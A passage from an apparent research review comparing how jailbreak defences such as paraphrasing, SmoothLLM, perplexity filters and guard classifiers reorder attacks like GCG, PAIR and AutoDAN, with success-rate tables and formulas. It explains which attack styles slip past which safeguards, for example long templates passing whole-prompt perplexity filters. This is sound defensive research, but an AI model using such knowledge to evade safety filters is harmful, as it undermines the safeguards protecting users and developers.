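The attack that leads without a defence falls to a success rate of 3% or less under every defence. Which attack then leads depends on the wording of the added text. The in-context attack leads under the self-reminder and RPO, and AutoDAN leads under goal prioritisation and DPP. AutoDAN's results vary most. It kept 81% of its successes under goal prioritisation and none under the self-reminder, even though both defences just add instructions to be safe. Kendall's tau-b with the undefended order is 0.28 for the self-reminder and for RPO, −0.26 for goal prioritisation and −0.30 for DPP.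 The two negative values deserve little weight because most of the defended scores are within a few requests of zero. However, under RPO, Base64 drops from 99% to 0% while the in-context attack drops from 69% to 42%, and this reversal is far too large to be noise.

I'd be careful about that 99%. I doubt that Llama-2-7B, a small model, could decode Base64 well enough to give useful answers to nearly every request. If the judge mainly checked for refusals, confused answers would have counted as successes, and the added text may have mostly turned confused answers into refusals.

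The defences also differ in their effect on the quality of the model's answers. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, Llama-2 had a win rate of 81% undefended, 83% with DPP, 79% with RPO, 65% with the self-reminder and 34% with goal prioritisation. The self-reminder did much worse here than Xie and colleagues' own tests would suggest.

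### Whether tuning favours some attacks

Zhou and colleagues ran the three attacks from RPO's tuning set on JailbreakBench's requests, with Llama Guard as the judge. They also report results for refusal examples and paraphrasing, which are discussed in the next part. The table omits Llama-2 because almost all scores on it were near zero.

| Model and attack | No defence | Refusal examples | RPO | Paraphrasing |
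|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna: PAIR | 82 | 27 | 16 | 25 |
| Vicuna: templates | 79 | 41 | 70 | 15 |
| Vicuna: GCG | 58 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen: PAIR | 68 | 16 | 4 | 13 |
| Qwen: templates | 58 | 50 | 45 | 47 |
| Qwen: GCG | 11 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5: PAIR | 76 | 8 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-3.5: GCG | 34 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5: templates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4: PAIR | 50 | 10 | 6 | 35 |
| GPT-4: GCG | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
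| GPT-4: templates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On both Vicuna and Qwen, the templates overtake PAIR when the defence is refusal examples or RPO. Without a defence, PAIR led by 3 points on Vicuna and 10 on Qwen, which is too little to be sure it was really ahead, but the defences clearly weakened PAIR more than the templates. With RPO on Qwen, the templates kept 78% of their successes and PAIR kept 6%.

All three attacks were in RPO's tuning set, so being in that set can't explain why the templates did so well. Zhou and colleagues blame Vicuna's weak safety training, but that can't fully explain it either, because RPO was very effective against PAIR on the same model. A more likely reason is that the tuning algorithm may seldom have picked the templates as the strongest attack to optimise against, since their success rate was 0% on Llama-2, the model used for tuning.

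A better test of tuning bias compares PAIR with TAP. The two methods are similar, but only PAIR was in the tuning set. Zhou and colleagues also ran both on HarmBench, a larger benchmark with 400 requests:

| Target model | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, RPO | TAP, no defence | TAP, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 50.3 | 32.5 | 53.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama-2 | 9.4 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.3 | 29.4 | 38.9 | 33.0 |
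| GPT-4 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 37.6 | 35.8 |

PAIR's survival share is lower than TAP's on all four models, as we would expect if tuning favoured TAP. But the difference is only three to five percentage points except on Llama-2, where both attacks score low. Any advantage TAP gets from tuning is therefore small.

On GPT-3.5, GCG's success rate fell from 42.6% to 9.3%, which moved it from first of six attacks to fifth. The other five kept their order, so GCG's fall is the only reason Kendall's tau between the two rankings is as low as 0.47. GCG was in RPO's tuning set, but its success rate also fell sharply under refusal examples, which were not tuned against it. Base64 was outside the tuning set, yet it never succeeded against RPO in Xiong and colleagues' test. How an attack works seems to matter more than whether the defence was tuned against it.

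### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested defences that change the user's text, including having ChatGPT paraphrase the prompt. A faithful paraphrase keeps the request but is unlikely to reproduce a string of gibberish token by token.

They used GCG suffixes, optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model. The last column shows how often the plain requests succeeded.

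| Target model | GCG, no defence | GCG, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's increase in the attack success rate. On Alpaca, plain requests nearly always succeeded, so the defence had little to remove. Alpaca's rate still fell slightly below that of the plain request because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase, and its refusal then went to Alpaca as the prompt. Jain and colleagues count this as a second possible benefit, since an attack must also get past the paraphraser's safety training.

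Paraphrasing also lowers answer quality for ordinary users. The drop on AlpacaEval was about 10% with Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% with Guanaco. In a few cases ChatGPT answered the question instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information.

Retokenisation is a gentler defence that keeps the text the same but splits it into different tokens. A model's tokeniser builds tokens by merging characters into longer pieces. Jain and colleagues skipped a random share of these merges, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". A suffix that depends on particular tokens may then stop working. With 40% of merges skipped, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. The success rate of plain requests rose slightly on Vicuna, from 6% to 11%, probably because safety training had covered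 only normally tokenised text. AlpacaEval win rates fell by 7 points on Vicuna and 4 on Guanaco.

These experiments tested only GCG, so they can't show any change in ranking. The 2024 review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* sensibly treats the paraphrasing result as a finding about gradient-based attacks as of late 2023.

### Which attacks paraphrasing should hurt

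The GCG results do suggest a simple prediction for other attacks. Let attack $A$ rely on an exact suffix and attack $B$ on a scenario or a persuasive argument, with undefended success rates $r_A$ and $r_B$. Let $q$ be the success rate of the plain request, and let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the shares of prompts that the paraphraser refuses or garbles. If a rewording destroys the suffix but keeps the scenario, the rates after paraphrasing are roughly

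$$A:\ (1-f_A)\,q\qquad\qquad B:\ (1-f_B)\,r_B$$

The suffix attack's original success rate no longer affects the comparison. With Vicuna's $q$ of 5% and equal refusal rates, a scenario attack that worked on 10% of requests would overtake a suffix attack that worked on 79%. On a model like Alpaca, where $q$ is 95%, paraphrasing should barely change the ranking.

Zhou and colleagues' results fit the first half of this prediction. GCG fell to 4% on both Vicuna and GPT-3.5. But GCG already trailed PAIR on all four models in the table, so paraphrasing could not produce the predicted reversal.

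The second half of the formula predicts poorly. PAIR writes readable prompts built on scenarios, so by the formula it should keep most of its successes after paraphrasing. It kept 70% on GPT-4, but only 30% on Vicuna, 29% on GPT-3.5 and 19% on Qwen. One explanation is that PAIR tries many wordings and keeps one that worked, so some of its successes depend on the particular wording, which a paraphrase changes.

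Fixed templates involve no such search for each request, so they should hold up better. On Qwen they did, keeping 81% of their successes and overtaking PAIR by 47% to 13%. On Vicuna they kept only 19%, a smaller share than PAIR kept. The templates and the defence were the same, so the difference must come mostly from how the two target models respond to a reworded template. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* (2024) likewise found that paraphrasing generally weakened its attack, by amounts that varied with the model. Attacks that rely on exact tokens are clearly fragile under paraphrasing, but how well a scenario survives it can't be predicted from the attack alone.

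The paraphraser's settings can also change the ranking, so two studies that both test "paraphrasing" can order the same attacks differently. Jain and colleagues limited the rewritten prompt to 100 tokens, which would hardly affect a one-sentence request with a suffix. AIM prompts average nearly 400 tokens, so the same limit would remove most of the text they depend on. The instruction also affects how often the paraphraser refuses. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) has GPT-4 rewrite the prompt and tells it not to refuse even if the text is harmful. That should lower $f$, particularly for attacks that state the harmful request openly.

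### Encoded prompts

An encoded prompt fits neither side of the prediction, because it has a meaning but depends on hiding that meaning in an unusual form. If the paraphraser decodes it, the target model gets something close to the plain request, and the success rate should fall to about $q$. If the paraphraser refuses, the attack usually fails. The attack keeps its advantage only if the paraphraser copies the encoded text unchanged. Neither Jain and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested this case.

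The closest evidence comes from *Evolving Security in LLMs* (Shang and Wei, 2025), which tested four attacks on ten models, with 500 samples per attack. Without a defence, the two most effective attacks on most models were CipherChat, which encodes the request, and ReNeLLM, which nests it inside a harmless-looking task. Goal prioritisation cut CipherChat's success rate to below 5% on various models. SmoothLLM did the same, in a version that Shang and Wei describe as combining paraphrasing and retokenisation with random changes to the text.

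SmoothLLM did poorly against ReNeLLM, and on GPT-4-turbo it made the attack more successful. GPT-4-turbo had been more vulnerable to CipherChat than to ReNeLLM before the defence, so the two attacks almost certainly swapped ranks. This is consistent with the idea that rewriting weakens attacks that rely on an unusual form more than those that rely on a scenario, but paraphrasing was only one part of the combined defence, so it is impossible to tell how much of the effect it caused.

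## Randomised smoothing

The original SmoothLLM only changes characters at random. It does not paraphrase or retokenise, unlike the combined version that Shang and Wei describe. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) built it on the finding that changing a tenth of the characters in a GCG suffix could cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to below 1%.

For each prompt, SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies and changes $q$ per cent of the characters in each. It can insert random characters, swap existing ones for random ones, or overwrite one continuous patch. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, since the defence has no information about whether there is a suffix or where it begins. The target model answers every copy, and a judge labels each response. If more than half the responses are labelled as jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of those. Otherwise, it returns one of the responses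 not labelled as jailbreaks.

The judge is therefore part of the defence as well as the evaluation. When most of the responses are harmful, SmoothLLM returns a harmful one, which is odd because a developer with a reliable judge could block it.

### What the vote does to a ranking

Suppose each altered copy of a prompt has the same independent chance $p$ of producing a jailbreak. With ten copies, at least six must succeed for the attack to get through, which happens with probability

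$$v(p)=\sum_{t=6}^{10}\binom{10}{t}p^t(1-p)^{10-t}$$

| Success rate per copy | 10% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting through the vote | 0.01% | 4.7% | 17% | 38% | 63% | 85% | 99.8% |

In a hypothetical example, attack $A$ succeeds on 80% of requests without a defence and attack $B$ on 69%. Altered copies of $A$'s successful prompts work 30% of the time, and altered copies of $B$'s work 70% of the time. If the model received a single altered copy, the success rates would be 24% and 48%. With the vote, they are about 4% and 59%. $B$ overtakes $A$ in both cases, but its success rate is about twice $A$'s with a single copy and about 15 times $A$'s with the vote.

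The vote alone can also reverse the order of two attacks. With the same undefended rates as before, suppose $A$'s copies succeed 45% of the time and $B$'s 50%. With a single altered copy, $A$ is just ahead, by 36% to 34.5%, but after the vote $B$ leads by 26% to 21%. When copies succeed about half the time, each extra percentage point of success per copy adds about 2.5 points to the chance of passing the vote. This effect grows with the number of copies, so changing $N$ alone can reorder two attacks.

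The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and an attack's average can hide large differences between its prompts. If copies of 30% of $A$'s prompts always worked and copies of the rest never did, the average would still be 30%, but the vote would remove nothing and $A$ would keep its 24%. Predicting a ranking under SmoothLLM therefore requires knowing the success rate of each prompt's copies.

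### The guarantee and its assumption

Robey and colleagues derive the defence's chance of success from an assumption that they call $k$-instability. A suffix is $k$-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least $k$ of its characters change, and still works when fewer do. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, which is $1-p$ in the earlier notation. The defence succeeds if the number $j$ of copies that jailbreak the model is at most half of $N$, so the defence success probability (DSP) is

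$$\mathrm{DSP}=\sum_{j=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\binom{N}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\,\alpha^{N-j}$$

For swaps, $\alpha$ depends on how many changes land in the suffix. If the prompt has $m$ characters, $s$ of them in the suffix, and the defence redraws $M$ in all,

$$\alpha=\sum_{i=k}^{M}h_i\,\beta_i,\qquad h_i=\frac{\binom{s}{i}\binom{m-s}{M-i}}{\binom{m}{M}}$$

$h_i$ is the chance that exactly $i$ of the redrawn characters are in the suffix. The factor $\beta_i$ is the chance that at least $k$ of those change, since a random draw sometimes produces the character that was already there. Robey and colleagues print $M$ instead of the suffix length in the first binomial coefficient, which must be a slip because the probabilities then don't add up to 1. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, use the correct coefficient.

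The guarantee depends sharply on $k$, the number of character changes needed to break the suffix. For a prompt of 168 characters with a 96-character suffix, about the average for GCG on Llama-2, a defence that uses ten copies and redraws 5% of characters will redraw eight characters per copy. The defence is almost certain to work if $k = 2$, and works about 66% of the time if $k = 5$. If $k = 8$, it practically never works, because all eight redrawn characters would have to land in the suffix. Raising $q$, the share of characters redrawn, to 10% increases the success rate for $k = 8$ to about 99%.

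The guarantee covers suffix attacks that meet the assumption and can be broken by no more changes than the defence makes. A role-play scenario generally doesn't meet the assumption, because a model can still follow a story with one letter in twenty wrong. *Breaking the Assumptions* explains that when an attack depends on the meaning of the whole prompt, the "suffix" is nearly the whole prompt and $k$ exceeds $M$. The sum for $\alpha$ then has no terms, so the theorem guarantees nothing, though SmoothLLM may still stop some of these attacks.

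Even GCG meets the assumption only approximately. Kumarappan and Mehrotra changed growing numbers of characters in attack prompts for Llama-2 and Vicuna and found that success rates decayed gradually instead of dropping to zero at some $k$. For GCG on Llama-2 with swaps, their fitted curve is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(k)=0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

This starts at about 30%, falls to 4% after six changes and levels off at 1.3%. PAIR's success generally fell more slowly and levelled off higher.

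They therefore replace $k$-instability with a weaker condition, in which a suffix with at least $k$ changed characters succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This multiplies the lower bound on $\alpha$ by $1-\varepsilon$. The new condition is more realistic, but they estimate $\varepsilon$ from success rates averaged over many prompts, while the condition applies to each suffix separately. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix works one time in twenty, or that one suffix in twenty works every time. The vote stops nearly all the attacks in the first case, but in the second it fails to stop the suffixes that always work.

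### SmoothLLM's results by attack

The main results in *SmoothLLM* are a poor basis for ranking attacks. Robey and colleagues used a list of refusal phrases to judge GCG, Llama Guard to judge PAIR, and GPT-4 to judge random search and AmpleGCG, which uses a trained model to generate suffixes like GCG's. They also plotted results for whichever combination of $N$ and $q$ worked best. In these results, GCG's success rate fell below 1%, and those of random search and AmpleGCG fell to near zero.

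In JailbreakBench, by contrast, random search kept about three quarters of its successes on Vicuna under SmoothLLM, but none on Llama-2. The attack's readable template was probably enough on Vicuna, while Llama-2 could be jailbroken only with the fragile suffix intact. In the journal version, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2025) claim "improved robustness" against the four attacks; they had claimed the state of the art in a 2024 revision of the preprint.

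A smaller comparison uses JailbreakBench's requests and judge throughout, with ten copies and 5% of characters changed. The success rates are in per cent.

| Target model | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, SmoothLLM | GCG, no defence | GCG, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82 | 47 | 58 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76 | 12 | 34 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 50 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

On Vicuna, smoothing left PAIR with 57% of its successes and GCG with 2%. PAIR was already ahead without the defence, so its lead grew. In the JailbreakBench data, GCG started ahead of PAIR on the same model but fell far behind after a similarly unequal reduction. Whether the order reversed therefore depended on the two attacks' success rates without the defence.

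PAIR's survival share was 16% on GPT-3.5 and 50% on GPT-4. The vote may account for part of this gap. Because six of ten copies have to succeed, a moderate difference in how well two models handle misspelt prompts can lead to a large difference in the result.

The kind of character change also affects the attack's success rate. With two copies of the prompt and 10% of characters changed, and with the attack required to succeed on both copies, GCG's success rate on Vicuna was 14% with swaps, 19% with insertions and 40% with patches. A patch sometimes misses the suffix entirely, which scattered swaps rarely do.

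### Semantic smoothing

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) keeps the vote but replaces the typing errors with rewrites that should preserve the meaning. The seven types of rewrite are correcting the spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. The target model produces the rewrites. One version of the defence uses the same type of rewrite for every copy, another picks types at random, and a third trains a small network to choose types suited to the prompt.

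Different rewrites should weaken different attacks. Spell-checking replaces much of a GCG suffix but leaves a fluent PAIR prompt almost unchanged. A summary may drop the fictional setting that a PAIR prompt depends on. In the tests, the trained network mostly chose summaries and reformatting for attack prompts, and spell-checking and verb changes for ordinary ones.

Ji and colleagues found prompts for 50 AdvBench requests on the undefended models and reused them against each defence. These are the success rates in per cent:

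| Model and attack | No defence | SmoothLLM, swaps | Spell-check | Paraphrase | Summary | Trained choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna: GCG | 100 | 0 | 14 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Vicuna: PAIR | 100 | 46 | 52 | 40 | 28 | 20 |
| Vicuna: AutoDAN | 100 | 56 | 50 | 52 | 28 | 26 |
| Llama-2: GCG | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2: PAIR | 86 | 36 | 60 | 48 | 28 | 24 |
| Llama-2: AutoDAN | 76 | 10 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

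On Llama-2, GCG ranks first without a defence but last, or tied for last, under all five defences in the table. Without a defence, it beat PAIR by only three requests out of 50, so PAIR may already have been the stronger attack. The evidence that GCG falls below AutoDAN is stronger, particularly with spell-checking, where AutoDAN still succeeds on 28% of requests.

All three attacks scored 100% on undefended Vicuna, so they could not be ranked because of a ceiling effect. With character swaps, GCG scored at least 46 points below the other two, a gap that even a very accurate measurement on the undefended model could not have predicted.

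Summarising reduces the success of both fluent attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, much further on Vicuna than character swaps do. GCG doesn't regain its rank, because summarising also removes most of its suffixes. PAIR and AutoDAN stay close on Vicuna, and which one ranks higher depends on the rewrite, while PAIR keeps a clear lead on Llama-2. The trained network's training set included PAIR and GCG prompts but no AutoDAN prompts, yet AutoDAN has no obvious advantage in the table.

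A few GCG prompts still work on Vicuna after rewriting, possibly because the suffixes have more meaning than they appear to. When Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts, 83 of the suffixes became recognisable instructions, such as requests for a particular tone or output format, and the other 17 disappeared. In a separate test, people shown one response and two paraphrased prompts picked the matching prompt 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A paraphrase can therefore preserve some of what the suffix contributed, which the simple prediction for paraphrasing in the previous section does not account for.

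The results also cover a single paraphrase without voting. On Llama-2, GCG's success rate was 10% after one paraphrase and 0% with voting over several, but PAIR's rose from 30% to 48%. If each PAIR prompt had a 30% chance of still working after a paraphrase, voting should have cut the success rate to around 5%. Either the prompts must differ greatly in how often they still work after paraphrasing, or the two paraphrasers must differ greatly. The latter is quite possible, since a different model wrote the single paraphrase.

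In the published version, which has the same title, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025) add the random-search attack and manually written jailbreaks, and report strong robustness to both.

### Certificates and audits from 2026

Semantic smoothing has no formal guarantee. It is hard to define a distance between two prompts that captures meaning, and newer certificates often still measure distance by counting edits. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes Certified Semantic Smoothing, which separates a prompt's structural tokens from those that carry its content, then classifies many small random samples of the content tokens. If an attacker has altered only a few content tokens, many samples will contain none of the altered ones.

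If an attacker has altered five of 100 content tokens, a random sample of ten misses all five about 58% of the time, and a sample of twenty about 32% of the time. Smaller samples tolerate more edits but give the classifier less text in which to recognise a harmful request. If the attacker has altered 40 tokens, a sample of ten misses them all less than 0.5% of the time. This kind of certificate can therefore cover a short suffix, but can hardly cover a scenario that makes up most of the prompt.

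*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) also claims a guarantee, along with good results against established and adaptive attacks. Such a guarantee can't establish how attacks rank unless every attack meets its assumptions.

*Breaking the Assumptions* audits smoothing on the attacks least likely to meet its assumptions. It tested 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Character changes increased the attacks' success rate. Semantic smoothing assumes that rewriting breaks an attack while keeping ordinary requests intact, and this assumption also failed on these prompts.

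That result is less favourable to semantic smoothing than the 2024 figures for PAIR, but the two sets of prompts differ. A public jailbreak that works for many people probably depends less on exact wording than a prompt that PAIR selected for one model. "Fluent attacks" may therefore be too broad a category for predicting how attacks rank under smoothing.

### Queries and answer quality

SmoothLLM needs $N$ responses for every prompt, including harmless ones, and a judge must assess each response. Robey and colleagues consider this efficient, because finding a GCG suffix takes about 256,000 queries and the defence uses at most 20. On their hardware, ten copies took about 4.2 seconds per prompt and two took about 3.7. The comparison slightly favours SmoothLLM, though, because an attacker can reuse a suffix once it is found, while the defence has to run its extra queries on every user's prompt.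 Semantic smoothing needs roughly twice as many generations, because the model must write each copy before answering it.

The vote may need more copies than these tests used. *Breaking the Assumptions* points out that with fewer than six copies, a standard 95% interval can't rule out an even chance of either outcome, even if all the copies agree. With ten, at least nine must agree to rule it out. A vote of seven to three could easily go the other way if the defence ran again on the same prompt.

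Random typing errors also reduce the quality of ordinary answers. Ji and colleagues measured the percentage of formatting and content constraints that responses satisfied, and the win rate on AlpacaEval:

| Defence | Vicuna, constraints | Vicuna, AlpacaEval | Llama-2, constraints | Llama-2, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 86.9 | 44.7 | 90.4 |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 18.7 | 58.7 | 14.3 | 67.9 |
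| SmoothLLM, patches | 29.2 | 70.1 | 25.8 | 75.2 |
| Summary | 29.1 | 63.1 | 25.7 | 73.7 |
| Trained choice | 44.2 | 84.4 | 31.1 | 81.9 |

The trained network avoids most of the loss on Vicuna but not on Llama-2. Its training set included other prompts from the same constraint test, which probably helped its score on that test.

Robey and colleagues describe the performance loss from SmoothLLM as modest. But on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, swapping 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies of the prompt lowered Llama-2's score from 33.8 to 24.8. They also tried a variant that answers the original prompt once the vote has found no jailbreak, and report that it fully restored instruction-following performance. As described, this variant would pass a GCG prompt to the model with its suffix intact, yet GCG's success rate against it on Vicuna was 0%, so the published description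 probably leaves out a step.

Heavy changes to the prompt can even raise an attack's measured success rate. At $q=20$ with few copies, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. That reply contained none of the refusal phrases used to judge GCG, so it counted as a jailbreak.

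## Perplexity filters and guard classifiers

Smoothing and paraphrasing alter the prompt to disrupt the attack, while a filter either blocks the prompt or passes it unchanged. With a fixed set of prompts, a filter can remove successes but not add them, so any change in the ranking depends on how many successes each attack loses.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a prompt $X$ made of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$,

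$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(X)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a draw from 20 equally likely ones. Ordinary prose scores low, and a GCG suffix scores high.

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the plain AdvBench requests, so all of those harmful requests passed. The filter measures only how unusual the wording is, so detecting harm is left to the target model. Their filter caught at least 99% of GCG prompts on each of five models.

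Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter against nine attacks in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails. On Vicuna-13B, the filter cut GCG's success rate from 89% to 3%. Five other attacks used the same prompts with and without the filter. All five kept all their successes, so their ranking relative to one another did not change.

One attack's fall can still lower the rank correlation a good deal. If the attack in place $k$ out of $n$ drops to the bottom and nothing else moves, $n-k$ pairs reverse and

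$$\tau=1-\frac{4(n-k)}{n(n-1)}$$

GCG's fall from second to last of the nine attacks would by itself give a tau of 0.61. The actual tau is 0.50 because the success rate of TAP, which searched afresh with the filter in place, rose from 53% to 83%. The filter blocked none of TAP's prompts, so it can't have caused the rise. Either two runs of TAP can differ by 30 points, or the 53% is a misprint. A misprint could explain why the paper gives the average undefended rate as 65% when the nine rates it prints average 62%. The other seven attacks keep their order.

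On Llama-3-8B, the same filter let 62% of the GCG prompts through, even though it targets this family of attacks, and GCG's success rate fell only from 13% to 10%. The threshold and the scoring model were the same as for Vicuna, so the suffixes found against Llama-3 must have had lower perplexity.

The filter's design also affects which attacks it catches. Suppose natural text has an average log perplexity of 3 and an attack suffix has 9 (both numbers are invented). A 15-token request with a 20-token suffix averages 6.4, but a 380-token template with a 25-token suffix averages only 3.4 because most of its tokens are natural text. A filter that averages over the whole prompt, with a threshold of 5, would stop the first prompt and pass the second. A windowed filter, which scores short stretches separately, would catch both.

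This probably explains why the random-search attack, which joins a long template to a suffix, succeeded almost as often with the perplexity filter as without it on Vicuna in JailbreakBench. *LatentBreak* (2025) used a sliding window of ten tokens instead, and the success rates of GCG, random search and AutoDAN all fell to near zero on the open models it tested. This comparison is not independent, because *LatentBreak* also introduces a rival attack that keeps its text natural. But the whole-prompt filter had no effect on AutoDAN in tests by Wang and colleagues, so two defences called "perplexity filter" can produce different rankings.

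Attacks with readable text generally get past both kinds. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) studied a related problem, instructions hidden in material that the model reads. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens and poorly against one that wrote readable text. Suffixes don't have to be gibberish. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports suffixes whose perplexity overlaps with that of ordinary instructions, though their advantage disappeared when a filter checked the meaning of the output instead.

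### How guard classifiers turn a label into a block

Guard classifiers check what a text means or what kind of text it is. Llama Guard is a Llama model fine-tuned on a list of hazards, such as violence and hate speech. It labels a text safe or unsafe, then names the category of any hazard. WildGuard, another fine-tuned language model, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a label.

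Prompt Guard is much smaller and is trained on prompts labelled as benign, jailbreaks or injections (text that tries to slip in instructions). It therefore detects signs of manipulation, while Llama Guard detects harmful subjects. Llama Guard should be more likely than Prompt Guard to flag a plainly worded request for malware, and less likely to flag a role-play template that contains a harmless question.

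The system replaces the response with a fixed refusal if the guard's label is one that the system blocks, or if its score is above a set threshold. An input guard classifies the prompt, including any disguise the attack applied, while an output guard classifies the answer, often together with the prompt.

A guard's measured performance can depend entirely on which of its labels count as a block. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that Prompt Guard caught nearly every prompt from nearly every attack, but also flagged every harmless prompt they tested. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the same guard let through between 94% and 99% of the TAP and DrAttack prompts. Xin and colleagues probably counted the injection label as a block, while Wang and colleagues did not. Attacks cannot be ranked against a guard that blocks everything, so the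 rest of this section uses Wang and colleagues' results for Prompt Guard.

### Erase-and-Check

An attacker can also add text that misleads the guard. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) address this problem in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* with a procedure called Erase-and-Check. It runs a screening model on the prompt, then deletes the last token and screens again, and continues until it has deleted $d$ tokens. If the screening model flags any version, the system blocks the prompt.

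Suppose the attacker appends a suffix $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request $P$. One of the shortened versions is then exactly $P$. If the screening model flags $P$, the procedure must block $P+\alpha$, whatever the suffix contains. Averaged over a set of harmful requests,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{is-harmful}(P)\big]\qquad\text{for all } |\alpha|\le d$$

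where each function is 1 if it flags the text and 0 if not. The guaranteed detection rate is therefore the screening model's accuracy on plain requests, and nobody needs to run an attack to measure it. It was 92% with Llama 2 as the screening model, on 520 AdvBench requests, and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task and tested on 120 requests.

Without the deletions, a 12-token suffix optimised against the DistilBERT classifier cut its detection rate to zero. Two faster variants of the deletion method restored most of the detection, but without a guarantee. One screened a random 30% of the shortened prompts and caught over 90% of these attacks. The other greedily deleted the tokens that most hid the harm and caught over 94% within nine steps.

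Other versions of the procedure handle additions elsewhere in the prompt, but they take longer to run. To handle a block of text inserted anywhere, the procedure must try deleting every stretch of up to $d$ tokens, and to handle scattered tokens, it must try deleting every subset of up to $d$ tokens. A 50-token prompt has 20,875 non-empty subsets of up to three tokens. With up to six deletions, the DistilBERT version took 28 seconds per prompt.

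The guarantee leaves little room to rank the attacks it covers, because their success rates are all at most 8% if the screening model detects 92% of plain requests. It does not cover attacks that reword the request, translate it or spread it over a conversation, because no deletion restores the original. It does not cover long templates either.

An attack that Erase-and-Check's guarantee doesn't cover can still usually fail. In JailbreakBench, the long AIM template succeeded once against Vicuna under this defence, while GCG succeeded 17 times. The screening model presumably flagged the template's wording. If GCG's suffixes were within the erase length, all 17 successes must have been requests that the screening model would have passed even without a suffix.

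### Nine attacks against nine guardrails

Wang and colleagues tested nine guardrails on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B: the perplexity filter, SmoothLLM, Llama Guard, WildGuard, Prompt Guard, GuardReasoner, GradSafe, GradientCuff and SelfDefend. Several came in two versions, making 13 set-ups. GradSafe and GradientCuff use the target model's gradients to detect attacks, and SelfDefend asks a second language model either whether the prompt is harmful or what its writer really wants. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

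Six of the nine attacks used the same 100 JailbreakBench requests: GCG, AutoDAN, TAP, LLM-Fuzzer, DrAttack and X-Teaming. LLM-Fuzzer mutates human-written templates, DrAttack splits a request into innocent-looking parts, and X-Teaming works over several turns of conversation. The other three attacks had their own requests: 1,000 public jailbreak prompts, 315 Bengali requests from the MultiJail collection, and 600 from the multi-turn ActorAttack. TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming ran afresh against each guardrail, while the other six reused fixed prompts.

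These are the success rates on Vicuna in per cent, with Kendall's tau-b between each defended ranking and the undefended one. "In" and "out" mean input and output guards.

| Attack | No guard | Llama Guard, in | Llama Guard, out | WildGuard, in | WildGuard, out | Prompt Guard, in | Guard-Reasoner, in | Guard-Reasoner, out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 96 | 97 | 97 | 92 | 93 | 98 | 94 | 90 |
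| GCG | 89 | 37 | 40 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 82 | 81 | 83 | 1 | 41 | 2 | 4 | 48 |
| DrAttack | 78 | 65 | 39 | 33 | 9 | 77 | 15 | 4 |
| AutoDAN | 66 | 46 | 61 | 1 | 3 | 24 | 2 | 1 |
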